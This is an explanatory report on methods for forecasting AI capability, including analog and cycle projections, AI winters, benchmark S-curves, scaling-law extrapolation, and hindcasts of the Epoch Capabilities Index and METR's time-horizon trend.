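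Projecting from similar past patterns works when the past contains many good matches and similar beginnings usually lead to similar outcomes. Good matches can be rare even in long records. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reported that he had searched five years of twice-daily weather data for the Northern Hemisphere and found many mediocre matches but no truly good ones. Good matches are much easier to find for a single local measurement, such as a city's electricity demand, because fewer things need to match.

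In short series, good matches can turn up by luck. Suppose the changes in a series are pure noise with a normal distribution, and the forecaster compares the last four changes with earlier sets of four. The correlation between two such sets is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so 5% of comparisons will give a correlation above 0.9. With 15 earlier sets, the chance of at least one such match is about 54% if the comparisons are independent. A chart of the match would look convincing, but the forecast would have no skill.

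A frontier series can't fall, but copying its earlier values would predict a fall, so the forecaster has to copy earlier changes instead. If AI capability has never levelled off, its history contains no plateau to copy, and the forecaster must use episodes from other technologies, as Wagenvoort does with completed S-curves.

Pretrained time-series models automate some of this work. Developers train a neural network, such as Amazon's Chronos-2, on many series from different fields, and the network can then forecast a new series without further fitting. It can learn trends and seasonal patterns, but it can also forecast by finding an earlier stretch of its input that resembles the most recent values and repeating what followed. Yuanzhao Zhang and William Gilpin reported in 2025 that pretrained models often forecast physical systems this way, and that a simple program that only copies was more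 accurate than leading models.

Copying past patterns makes sense for a system that keeps returning to similar states. It is much less promising for METR's time horizon, because almost none of the metric's past values will recur. Success on physical systems or electricity demand is therefore weak evidence of how well a pretrained model would forecast AI capability. Testing that would require a hindcast on AI data against the average-change baseline, excluding any model whose training data included the outcomes.

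### Cycles with a known period

Seasonal forecasts are the clearest success for cycle methods. The simplest one repeats the value from one full period earlier:

ŷ_(t+τ) = y_(t+τ−P)

where P is the period and τ is no longer than P. For hourly electricity demand, P could be 168 hours, so the forecast for next Monday at 6 p.m. is demand last Monday at 6 p.m. This often beats "no change", because people cook, travel and switch on lights at similar times each week.

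The calendar fixes the period of a weekly cycle, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate it and the projected pattern can't drift out of phase with the real one. A year of data also contains 52 cycles, enough to check whether the pattern is real and test it on weeks not used to find it. When the period is known, even a few repetitions are useful. If the forecaster averages the same hour over n weeks and the random variation in each week has standard deviation σ, the forecast error has standard deviation σ√(1 + 1/n). With two weeks of data, this is only 22% larger than it would be if the forecaster knew the true average.

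A cycle is much harder to project when its period isn't fixed. Suppose the length of each cycle varies independently, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the average length. Even if the forecaster knows the average exactly, the timing error four cycles ahead has a standard deviation of half a cycle, which is enough for a bust to occur when the forecast predicted a boom.

### How random shocks make waves

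In 1927 the Soviet economist Eugen Slutsky showed that a series can look cyclical even when no cycle produced it. He added up random numbers from lottery draws in overlapping groups. The totals rose and fell in smooth waves, and one stretch closely resembled a historical index of British business cycles.

The digits of π behave like random numbers and make a convenient example, because nobody can accuse the forecaster of choosing them. The first 20 are 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5, 8, 9, 7, 9, 3, 2, 3, 8 and 4. Adding the first five gives 14, the second to sixth give 20, and so on:

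14, 20, 21, 23, 27, 25, 21, 27, 30, 32, 38, 36, 30, 24, 25, 20

On a chart, this would look like a long boom followed by a bust, because neighbouring totals share four of their five digits and so have a correlation of 0.8. One run of high digits (8, 9, 7, 9) raises several totals in a row.

The total rose from 14 to 38 in ten steps, so a forecaster who assumes a 20-step cycle would expect the next low ten steps after the peak and the next high ten steps after that. The low comes one step late, at a total of 18. But when the high is due, the total is only 24, close to the long-run average of 22.5. Totals five or more steps apart have no digits in common, so the best possible forecast that far ahead is the average.

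Shocks like this can accumulate in AI research in many ways. A surprising result can attract money, students and press coverage for several years, and a public failure can put investors off for just as long. If these events happen at random and their effects overlap, the field will go through booms and slumps with no regular period.

### Long waves, hype and AI winters

In the 1920s another Soviet economist, Nikolai Kondratiev, proposed that capitalist economies move in waves of roughly 50 years. Later writers tied the waves to major technologies such as railways and electricity. Industrial economies have existed for only four or five waves of that length, and Slutsky's result is a good reason not to treat so few as proof of a regular cycle. METR's data cover about a seventh of one wave. An AI forecaster would therefore have to take the wave's length and phase entirely from economic history,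 and then assume that benchmark scores follow the same cycle.

The hype cycle, from the consultancy Gartner, applies to individual technologies. CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* lists its five phases as an innovation trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope of enlightenment and a plateau of productivity. Despite the name, each technology goes through the sequence once, so forecasters can't tell from its own history how long the phases will last.

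Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the hype cycle in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies with Gartner's reports. They still think hype is real and worth studying, and suggest looking for the peak, disappointment and recovery of expectations within established models of a technology's life cycle. That seems reasonable, but the curve describes expectations, which can collapse while the technology keeps improving. The curve also has no fixed timescale. A forecaster who says that AI is near the peak has predicted neither a benchmark score nor a date, so nobody can calculate the forecast's error.

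Funding for AI and interest in it dropped sharply from about 1974, after early research failed to deliver what its supporters had promised, and again from about 1987, when the market for expert systems and the specialised computers that ran them collapsed. These periods are known as AI winters, and many people have since predicted another.

The two winters began about 13 years apart. Projecting that interval forwards would have predicted new winters around 2000 and 2013. But by 2013 a boom was under way, because a neural network called AlexNet had won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin the year before. This check is informal and uses approximate dates, but two winters don't provide enough data for a much better test.

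A third AI winter would hardly have made the next one easier to forecast. Suppose it had begun 17 years after the second. The average interval would be 15 years, but with only two intervals, a standard 95% prediction interval for the next would extend 44 years on either side of that average. The lower limit would be negative, so the forecast would not even rule out start dates that had already passed. Seasonal methods avoid this problem because they use data with a known period and many repetitions, which the AI cycle lacks.

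Capability can also change independently of funding. Computer chess kept improving through the second AI winter, and in 1988 the computer Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament game. A winter could at most slow the growth of a frontier series.

The cycle view is much more persuasive about funding. Investors copy one another, expectations can run ahead of revenue, and money can disappear much faster than technical knowledge. If progress depends on spending more each year on computing power and research, a collapse in funding would eventually slow it, even if no technical limit were near. A capability trend fitted only to boom years would not reflect this risk. Forecasters can't predict from two past winters when the next one will come, but those winters are a good reason to track investment separately and to allow for slower growth if it falls.

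## Forecasting scores on individual AI benchmarks

Forecasters of a single benchmark score usually assume that it follows an S-curve with a ceiling at or near 100%. This removes most of the difficulty of estimating the ceiling, but they still have to choose which variable to predict the score from and which models to fit the curve to.

### One step or two

A one-step forecast links the score directly to an input x. This is either the model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it:

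y = σ(ax + b)

Here y is the score as a fraction and σ is the logistic function. The forecaster fits a and b to past frontier scores, then uses the curve to predict the score at a later date or a larger amount of compute.

A two-step forecast goes through a measure of general ability, z. The forecaster fits a straight line from the input to ability, then an S-curve from ability to the score:

z = cx + d

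y = σ(ez + f)

Suppose the best models gain 60 ability points a year, and each point adds 0.02 to the log-odds of success on a benchmark. The log-odds then rise by 1.2 a year, so a top score of 30% should become 59% after one year and 83% after two.

Substituting the line into the S-curve gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which is the one-step formula with a = ec and b = ed + f. Both methods therefore produce the same kind of curve and differ only in the data used to fit it. For a new benchmark, a one-step forecast has to estimate the slope from a handful of record scores. A two-step forecast can estimate c and d from years of ability data, and e and f from the scores of every model tested on the benchmark, including small models that never set a record.

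But the forecaster has to assume that the relationship between general ability and benchmark scores will stay the same. If developers start training their models heavily on programming, for example, coding scores will be higher than general ability predicts.

### A backtest on 38 models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six versions of these methods. Each version predicted the score from either release date or compute, either directly or through one of two ability measures. One measure was the first principal component, a weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer.

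Elo ratings are available for almost all leading models and have no maximum, whereas the principal component stops rising once models have saturated all its benchmarks. But an Elo rating measures a model's strength only relative to the other models in the pool, so a forecast of next year's rating describes how strong a model would look compared with today's.

The data came from 38 openly available models and six benchmarks covering mathematics, science questions, following instructions and other kinds of reasoning. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of nearly equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and finally used the first three to predict the fourth. They counted errors only on frontier models and reported the root mean squared error (RMSE), which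 gives large misses more weight than the mean absolute error does:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (y_t − ŷ_t)² ]

| Path to the score | From release date | From compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through the first principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

An error of 0.082 is 8.2 percentage points. Using the principal component as an intermediate step cut the date method's error by about a third, and using Elo cut it by about a quarter. Pimpale and colleagues conclude that release date is a better input than compute, but that holds only for the two-step versions. The two columns also cover different sets of models, because the compute column's frontier consists of the best scores for a given amount of compute rather than the best scores to date.

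Forecasting from compute through Elo did worst by a wide margin, even though the straight line from compute to Elo fitted the frontier models well. All four lines in the study had an R² above 0.91, meaning that each explained more than 91% of the variation in ability along the frontier. A forecaster could not have told from the fit of that line that the method would do badly.

Part of the error comes from the second step. When Pimpale and colleagues gave the S-curve each model's actual Elo rating, its predictions were still off by 0.080 across all models, frontier or not. Some of the scores were also odd. Qwen2 72B scored 38% on the mathematics benchmark and its stronger successor, Qwen2.5 72B, scored 1%, which looks more like a problem with answer formats than a loss of ability. Because the S-curve is fitted to every model, the fit includes such errors.

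The test was also short, with some windows lasting only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts. They did not include a "no change" baseline, which is hard to beat over two months.

The scores in the paper's appendix allow a rough comparison with a "no change" forecast, which carries the best earlier score forward. If the four groups contain ten, ten, nine and nine models, this forecast gives 24 errors on scores that set or equalled a record. The RMSE is 0.10 if all 24 errors are pooled, and 0.06 if it is calculated for each benchmark in each window and then averaged. The paper doesn't make clear which kind of average it used. The two-step date methods narrowly beat "no change" on the pooled figure, but none of the six methods beats it on the averaged one.

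About 96% of the squared error of the "no change" forecast comes from one window in the spring of 2024, mostly because of large gains by Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B. The backtest therefore mainly tests which method best predicted a single burst of progress. It is reasonable evidence that an ability measure improves date-based forecasts, but very weak evidence that any of these methods has skill.

### The forecasts for January 2026

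Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents, which use software tools to complete tasks with many steps: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (cybersecurity) and RE-Bench (research engineering in machine learning). The path from date through Elo had come second in the backtest, but they used it because companies no longer publish the training compute of most leading models, and many of those models lack some of the benchmark scores needed to calculate the principal component.

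Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple setup and 62% with the best public setup. The researchers therefore made two forecasts, one fitted only to results from their simple setup and one that also included the best results on public leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Simple setup, January 2026 | Best public setup, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
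| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is the level of a human expert, and Pimpale and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.67. Their introduction gives slightly different forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, 55% and 85%, which shows why a forecast needs one official version. The best reported SWE-bench Verified score in early 2026 was 80.9%, between the two forecasts.

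The choice of setup changes the SWE-bench forecast by 33 points, four times the RMSE of the best method in the backtest. A forecast is therefore hard to grade unless it specifies the tools. The 87% forecast also assumed a ceiling of 100%, but OpenAI's later audit suggested that a model with no memorised answers might be unable to score above about 84%.

With the best public setups, the median forecast date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For 90% on Cybench, the median was December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. For human-level performance on RE-Bench, the median was also December 2026, but the interval spanned almost eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033. All three intervals extend much further after the median than before it. If the fitted slope could be half or twice its central value,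 the time to reach a target could double or halve, and doubling adds more time than halving removes.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low, because nearly all their data came from models that predated reasoning models. They also forecast 11 months ahead with a method they had tested over a few months at most.

### Extrapolating from smaller or earlier training runs

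Companies that train models can also extrapolate from small versions that are cheap to train, or from measurements taken early in a large training run.

This approach grew out of scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's loss falls smoothly, as a power of the compute that goes into training. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token (a word or part of a word) it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Benchmark scores have been less orderly. David Owen found in 2024 that compute predicted average performance across the tasks of a large test suite called BIG-Bench, but not performance on individual tasks. The same year Samir Gadre and colleagues tried going through the loss x, which amounts to another two-step method:

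y = a × e^(cx) + b

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in that study and found that only 18, or 39%, followed such a curve closely. On some of the others, scores got worse as the loss improved, or rose and then fell. Others were too noisy to show a trend, or stayed flat until a sudden jump. A jump may be the steep part of an S-curve, but a forecaster who has data only from the flat part can't tell when the jump will come.

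Lourie and colleagues got the 39% by sorting tasks by the shape of their curves. They did not measure errors on held-out models, so the figure is not a success rate for forecasts. A forecast can be usable even when the curve is noisy, and it can fail if a smooth curve bends just after the last observation.

The shape of the trend also depended on experimental details. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the scores of Gadre's models rose and fell, while models from a later project by Ian Magnusson and colleagues followed a clean trend. The two projects differed in model design and the number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the later models showed no trend, which Lourie and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of losses those models covered. A trend was visible in Gadre's models, which covered a wider range.

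Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured errors on held-out data using copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved at different points in its training. They fitted three kinds of curve to its scores from the first 80,000 training steps and predicted its scores at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much compute. One was a sigmoid in the logarithm of the number of steps, which is the one-step method with compute as its input. Another predicted the loss first, then the score from the loss.

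The third went through what they call a proxy metric. They gave the model a solution written by an expert (in these tests, a stronger language model) and checked at every token how well the model's predictions matched what the expert wrote next. One version records how often the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses. A model can do better on this measure long before it can solve the problem itself. The formula is a weighted average over the tokens:

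proxy = Σ (w_t × m_t) / Σ w_t

where m_t measures the match at token t, and the weight w_t can emphasise rare tokens or places where the model is uncertain. Ten measures and eight weightings gave 80 proxies. For each benchmark, Patel and colleagues chose the proxy that extrapolated best within the early part of training, so the choice did not use the final result. The table shows the errors for four of the ten benchmarks, as fractions of the full score.

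| Benchmark | Sigmoid of compute | Through the loss | Through a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.105 | 0.094 | 0.003 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.129 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| ARC Easy | 0.036 | 0.001 | 0.049 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.000 | 0.086 | 0.069 |
| Average of all ten | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.024 |

On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, the sigmoid overshot the final score by about 0.11. All three curves had an R² above 0.9 on the early scores, so the quality of the fit again did not indicate which curve would forecast best.

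The proxies roughly halved the average error, but they gave the most accurate forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues describe them as comparable to the best alternative on the other five. That description is generous, since on OpenBookQA the proxy missed by about 7 points and the plain sigmoid was almost exactly right. All ten results also come from the last checkpoint of a single model, so an unusual training run would affect them all.

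Whether an intermediate step helps at all is in dispute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, report that a direct fit from training compute extrapolates better than a two-stage one, because the errors of the two stages compound. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, keeping the ratio of training data to model size fixed, and found that the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law:

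−ln(accuracy) = A × C^(−k)

where C is compute, and A and k are constants. If k is such that the left side halves with every tenfold increase in compute, a model that scores 50% will score 71% with ten times the compute and 84% with a hundred times.

This result differs from the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, in which the ability measures helped, because the two studies dealt with different problems. Krajewski and colleagues controlled how they trained their models, so compute already carried most of the relevant information and an extra step could add little except error. The 38 models in the backtest came from many developers with different methods and data. Unlike a release date, an ability measure captures some of those differences.

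Irregular curves can also be forecast without a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that used the training histories of many open models to learn how accuracy tends to change. It also worked on model families it had not seen. Its predictions on 66 tasks had a mean absolute error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws (a skill of 0.44). These figures do not show how either method compares with a simpler baseline.

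All of this helps a developer much more than an outsider. An outsider usually has neither the small models nor the early checkpoints, and would also have to forecast how much compute the company will use. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, an 18-fold increase takes about three years, and training methods would change in that time. These curves leave out the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer, which can raise a score without a larger training run.

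### Tests of standard forecasting methods

In their study of dated questions, Thomas and colleagues also used 19 models and 12 datasets to compare general-purpose methods for forecasting a model's accuracy on the next month's or year's questions.

Besides the average of all past scores and persistence (their name for a "no change" forecast), they tried a straight line and four more elaborate methods. Simple exponential smoothing averages past scores but gives recent ones more weight:

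s_t = αy_t + (1 − α)s_(t−1)

The forecast is the latest value of s. With α = 0.5, the latest score gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Damped Holt adds a trend that fades, so the forecast τ periods ahead is

ŷ_(t+τ) = s_t + (φ + φ² + … + φ^τ) × b_t

where s_t is now the smoothed level, b_t is the latest estimate of the trend, and φ is a number below 1. If φ is 0.8, the forecast can never move more than four times the current trend away from s_t, however far ahead it looks. ARIMA predicts a series from its own recent values or changes and its recent forecast errors. The remaining method was the pretrained model Chronos-2.

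The table shows skill against "no change", calculated from the mean absolute errors. The last column shows a separate test on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with known publication dates. Thomas and colleagues used public results for 28 models in that test.

| Method | Yearly steps | Monthly steps | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | −0.54 | −0.25 | −0.82 |
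| Straight line | −0.38 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Damped Holt | −0.18 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| ARIMA | −0.13 | 0.18 | −0.21 |
| Exponential smoothing | −0.04 | 0.21 | −0.07 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.03 | 0.23 | −0.04 |

Over yearly steps, only Chronos-2 beat the "no change" forecast, by 3%, and the straight line did much worse. Over monthly steps, every method except the plain average beat "no change", probably because each month has fewer questions and so a noisier score, so averaging over several months helps. Exponential smoothing, which assumes no trend, did almost as well as Chronos-2, so most of the gain seems to have come from reducing noise. On LiveCodeBench, no method beat "no change".

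Each of these series follows a fixed model whose score changes only as the questions get newer, so these results don't show that trends are useless for forecasting AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, for instance, did better on questions drawn from more recent news articles but worse at matching citations in more recent scientific papers. A forecast of no change from one year to the next was off by an average of only 2 points in these data, whereas newer models raised the best score on SWE-bench Pro by 57 points in eight months.

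The errors were also far from independent. If a month's questions happen to be hard, every model's score drops. Over monthly steps, forecasting no change gave an error 19.8% lower than forecasting the average of past scores. When Thomas and colleagues removed the part of the error that all 19 models shared on the same dataset in the same month, the advantage fell to 3.3%.

### Benchmarks too new to have a trend

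Forecasters may most want a prediction for a benchmark that has just come out, but there are no past scores to extrapolate from. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation released its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of interactive environments that humans can all solve, in March 2026, and the best AI model scored 0.5%.

A single score gives no trend to extrapolate, so a one-step forecast was impossible. A two-step forecast was possible in principle, because the forecaster could extrapolate general ability from older data, but the near-zero launch scores revealed almost nothing about how ability translates into success. Suppose ability rises by 7 points in six months, about the recent pace of the ECI. A score of 0.5% would become 1% if each point adds 0.1 to the log-odds of success, 4% if each adds 0.3, and 58% if each adds 0.8.

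On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to the foundation's page on that model. That made two record scores about four months apart, which is enough to fit a curve but not to test it. A straight line through them reaches 40% by early September, an exponential reaches an impossible 120%, and a sigmoid reaches 66%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

The sigmoid's forecast is very close, but it is weak evidence that sigmoids forecast well. The comparison was made in hindsight and has only one outcome, and any two-parameter curve can be fitted exactly to two points. The first score and its date are also uncertain. The foundation's original report gave the best launch score as 0.37%, which would raise the forecast to 68%. Dating the 0.5% score from February, when Anthropic released the model that earned it, would lower the forecast to 56%.

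The choice of harness mattered much more. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's context-management features, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The sigmoid forecast was 3 points too high for the standard harness and 34 points too low for the other, so a forecast for a new benchmark needs to specify the harness in advance.

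Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose similarly, but more slowly. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The tier had 50 problems at launch, so 5% meant two or three correct answers, and one more would have added 2 points. Epoch AI replaced the problem set in June 2026, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The launch score therefore comes from a different test than the final score, which is based on 43 problems.

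When a benchmark has no trend to extrapolate, a forecaster might use the growth rate from another hard benchmark. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the log-odds of success rose by about 5.7 a year between launch and saturation. Applying that rate to ARC-AGI-3 from its launch gives a forecast of 6% for September 2026, but the actual score was 62.7%. The forecast was too low even though it used a growth rate that nobody could have fully known until that same month.

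## Extrapolating capability indices and task time horizons

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon don't saturate the way single benchmarks do, because their scales have no maximum. Forecasters can therefore extrapolate their trends years ahead, and both now have enough history for a rough test of such forecasts.

### Scales without a ceiling

In the ECI's model, a benchmark score depends on the gap between an AI model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D. On a benchmark with slope 1 and difficulty 0, a score of 90% implies a C of 2.2, and 99% implies 4.6. A perfect score would imply infinite capability, which means the benchmark is too easy to measure the model. A harder benchmark gives a finite estimate again, so the scale can continue as long as people can make harder benchmarks.

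The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They also left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale is least reliable at the top, where forecasters most need it. Few models have scored well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how hard those benchmarks are.

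The time horizon has no ceiling because tasks can be arbitrarily long. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to complete it, whereas the ECI infers difficulty from AI models' scores. METR fits each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the estimates for older ones. Those estimates change only when METR revises its tasks or methods, as it did in January and March 2026.

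### A hindcast of the ECI

At half-year intervals from autumn 2023 to spring 2026, the best scores in Epoch AI's table were 125.8, 126.9, 136.6, 144.9, 150.0 and 157.9. The five gains average 6.4 points, so a random walk with drift forecasts 164.3 for September 2026. The gains have a standard deviation of 3.4, and the interval formula used earlier for technology costs gives a 95% interval of 154 to 175. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra, released that September, at 167. The forecast was 2.7 points too low, while a forecast of no change would have been 9.1 points too low, which gives a skill of 0.71.

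The table repeats the exercise from each earlier date, using only the gains up to that point.

| Outcome date | Forecast | Actual | Error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 128.0 | 136.6 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Spring 2025 | 142.0 | 144.9 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Autumn 2025 | 151.3 | 150.0 | −1.3 | 5.1 |
| Spring 2026 | 156.1 | 157.9 | 1.9 | 7.9 |
| September 2026 | 164.3 | 167.0 | 2.7 | 9.1 |

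Across all five forecasts, the skill is 0.57. The method is the baseline that assumes the average past change continues, so these figures show that the ECI has a usable trend, but not that a more sophisticated method would do better.

The first forecast was poor because it was based on only one small gain, and reasoning models then arrived. Extending that gain of 1.1 points per half-year from spring 2024 to September 2026 gives 132, which is 35 points too low. The next four forecasts were all good, which is encouraging, but they all come from the period after reasoning models arrived.

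This also falls short of a real-time test, because the six values include Epoch AI's later revisions and the 167 comes from an even later estimate. The result depends on the end date too, because the record stood at 162.5 until GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. In a test that ended in August, the forecast would have been a point or two too high.

### A published forecast for the index

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues forecast that frontier capability would reach about 4.4 of their original units in October 2028, up from GPT-5's 2.65. They extended a linear trend of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

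Converting the forecast's units to ECI points allows a rough check of its first year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's June 2024 version scored 1.81 in the forecast's units, and its ECI score is 130 while GPT-5's is 150, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. The forecast's slope is then 13 points a year. Extending it from GPT-5 gives a score of 164 for September 2026, with a range of 161 to 167 based on the slope's interval. The actual score was 167, at the top of that range.

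They also converted the 2028 forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, but this conversion is less reliable. They fitted it to a random 60% of the models with known time horizons and checked it on the rest, where capability explained 85% of the variation in log time horizon. Individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%, so combining them helps. But a random split leaves recent models in the fitting data, so it does not test whether the relationship will hold for future models. It is also unclear what they mean by a week. Their rounded formula converts a capability of 4.4 units into about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of continuous time or 48 working weeks.

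Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the forecast could fail if growth in computing power slowed or AI sped up AI research. A line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's capabilities. They chose that date as the worst case because reasoning models were about to appear.

They also tried to detect such changes automatically, by fitting two straight lines and having a computer choose where they meet. On the real data, the break came around April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In simulations, the method usually found a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated series that had none. If one series in ten really accelerated and the method caught every case, only 23% of its detections would be correct, so a forecaster who switched to the steeper line after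 each detection would often do so when growth had not accelerated.

### Scoring METR's first forecast

The first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) reported a doubling time of 212 days for time horizons, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. The 207 days quoted earlier comes from a revision. The newest model it measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, which had a time horizon of about 60 minutes.

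Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later, so the trend's forecast for it is 60 × 2^(273/212) = 147 minutes. For Opus 4.6, which came out after 346 days, the forecast is 186 minutes. METR measured 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6.

Kwa and colleagues also reported a much shorter doubling time of 104 days for models from 2024. The table gives log-scale scores for both rates and for a forecast that weights the two growth rates equally.

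| Forecast | Opus 4.5 (minutes) | Opus 4.6 (minutes) | Mean log error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 60 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Doubling every 212 days | 147 | 186 | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| Equal weight | 233 | 335 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Doubling every 104 days | 370 | 602 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Measured | 320 | 719 | | |

METR's main trend had about half the error of a "no change" forecast, but it was far too slow. It would not have reached Opus 4.6's 719 minutes until March 2027, more than a year after the model came out. The revised doubling time of 207 days barely improves the forecasts, giving 150 and 191 minutes. Even a doubling time of 171 days, the fast end of METR's interval, gives 244 minutes for Opus 4.6. That interval was too narrow for a forecast because it leaves out future shocks.

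The faster rate did extremely well, but METR shouldn't be credited with its skill of 0.92. Kwa and colleagues had much less confidence in that rate, because it rested on only about six models, and they didn't use it for their main forecast. The two outcomes are also closer to one independent observation than two, since both models came from Anthropic and were released only 73 days apart.

The measurements are uncertain, with error bars that have typically been a factor of two in each direction, according to a later METR note by one of the paper's main authors. On the older set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The forecast of 147 minutes (2 hours 27 minutes) falls inside that interval, so the Opus 4.5 result alone could not have shown that the trend was too slow.

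METR also changed its measurements during the test. It revised the tasks in January 2026, and a correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 is the corrected figure, but the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 predates the correction. If the 320 is lowered by the full 20%, to 256, the slow trend's skill rises to 0.51 and the fast trend's falls to 0.86, so the ranking stays the same.

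### What the miss means for longer forecasts

METR used the trend to forecast when AI would reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours). The central estimate was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. At the faster rate, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028.

Growth since then has made the main forecast look too late. If the time horizon went back to its long-run average of doubling every 212 days, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would reach 167 hours in April 2028, before METR's interval begins.

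Kwa and colleagues explained why an error in the slope shifts the forecast date so much. They started from OpenAI's o1, with a time horizon of 39 minutes, and used a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, AI would reach a time horizon of one month after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If o1's true time horizon were half as long, AI would need one more doubling and get there only 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would get there 4.8 years later.

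They also warned that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the growth rate and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work. They expected limits on computing power to slow the trend somewhat, but thought training models to carry out long sequences of actions was more likely to speed it up. They expected a further boost once AI could do much of the work of AI research. They were right that growth might speed up, but their main forecast did not include a speedup.

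The later METR note still counts the long-run slope among the things the paper did well. This is generous, because the same note estimates about sixfold growth in the nine months after the paper, or one doubling every three and a half months.

### How the choice of window changes the trend

Before publishing anything, METR found that its estimate depended on the window of data it used. Nine models from 2023 and 2024 gave a doubling time of about six months, while the 2024 models alone gave about three. Kwa and colleagues decided that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust, so they wrote 66 very short tasks, most of which take people a few seconds, to add GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the series. The longer history made the estimate steadier but the forecast less accurate.

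METR's January 2026 update shows how much the estimated growth rate still depends on the period used to fit the trend. The last two columns of the table project each rate forward from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 719 minutes.

| First year of data | Doubling time | Growth per year | 167 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | June 2027 |
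| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | January 2027 |

The dates differ by just over a year, but the forecasts diverge quickly as they extend further ahead. Two years after Opus 4.6, the slowest rate gives a time horizon of 156 hours and the fastest gives about 3,500 hours.

METR published these rates a week before Opus 4.6 came out, so that model provides a small test of how well they forecast. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes at these rates gives 6.9, 7.8 and 9.4 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR measured 12. All three forecasts were too low, but each measurement could be off by a factor of two, so the test can't rule out any of the rates. If the March correction grew steadily from zero in early 2024 to 20% two years later, it would lengthen the 89-day estimate to only about 93 days.

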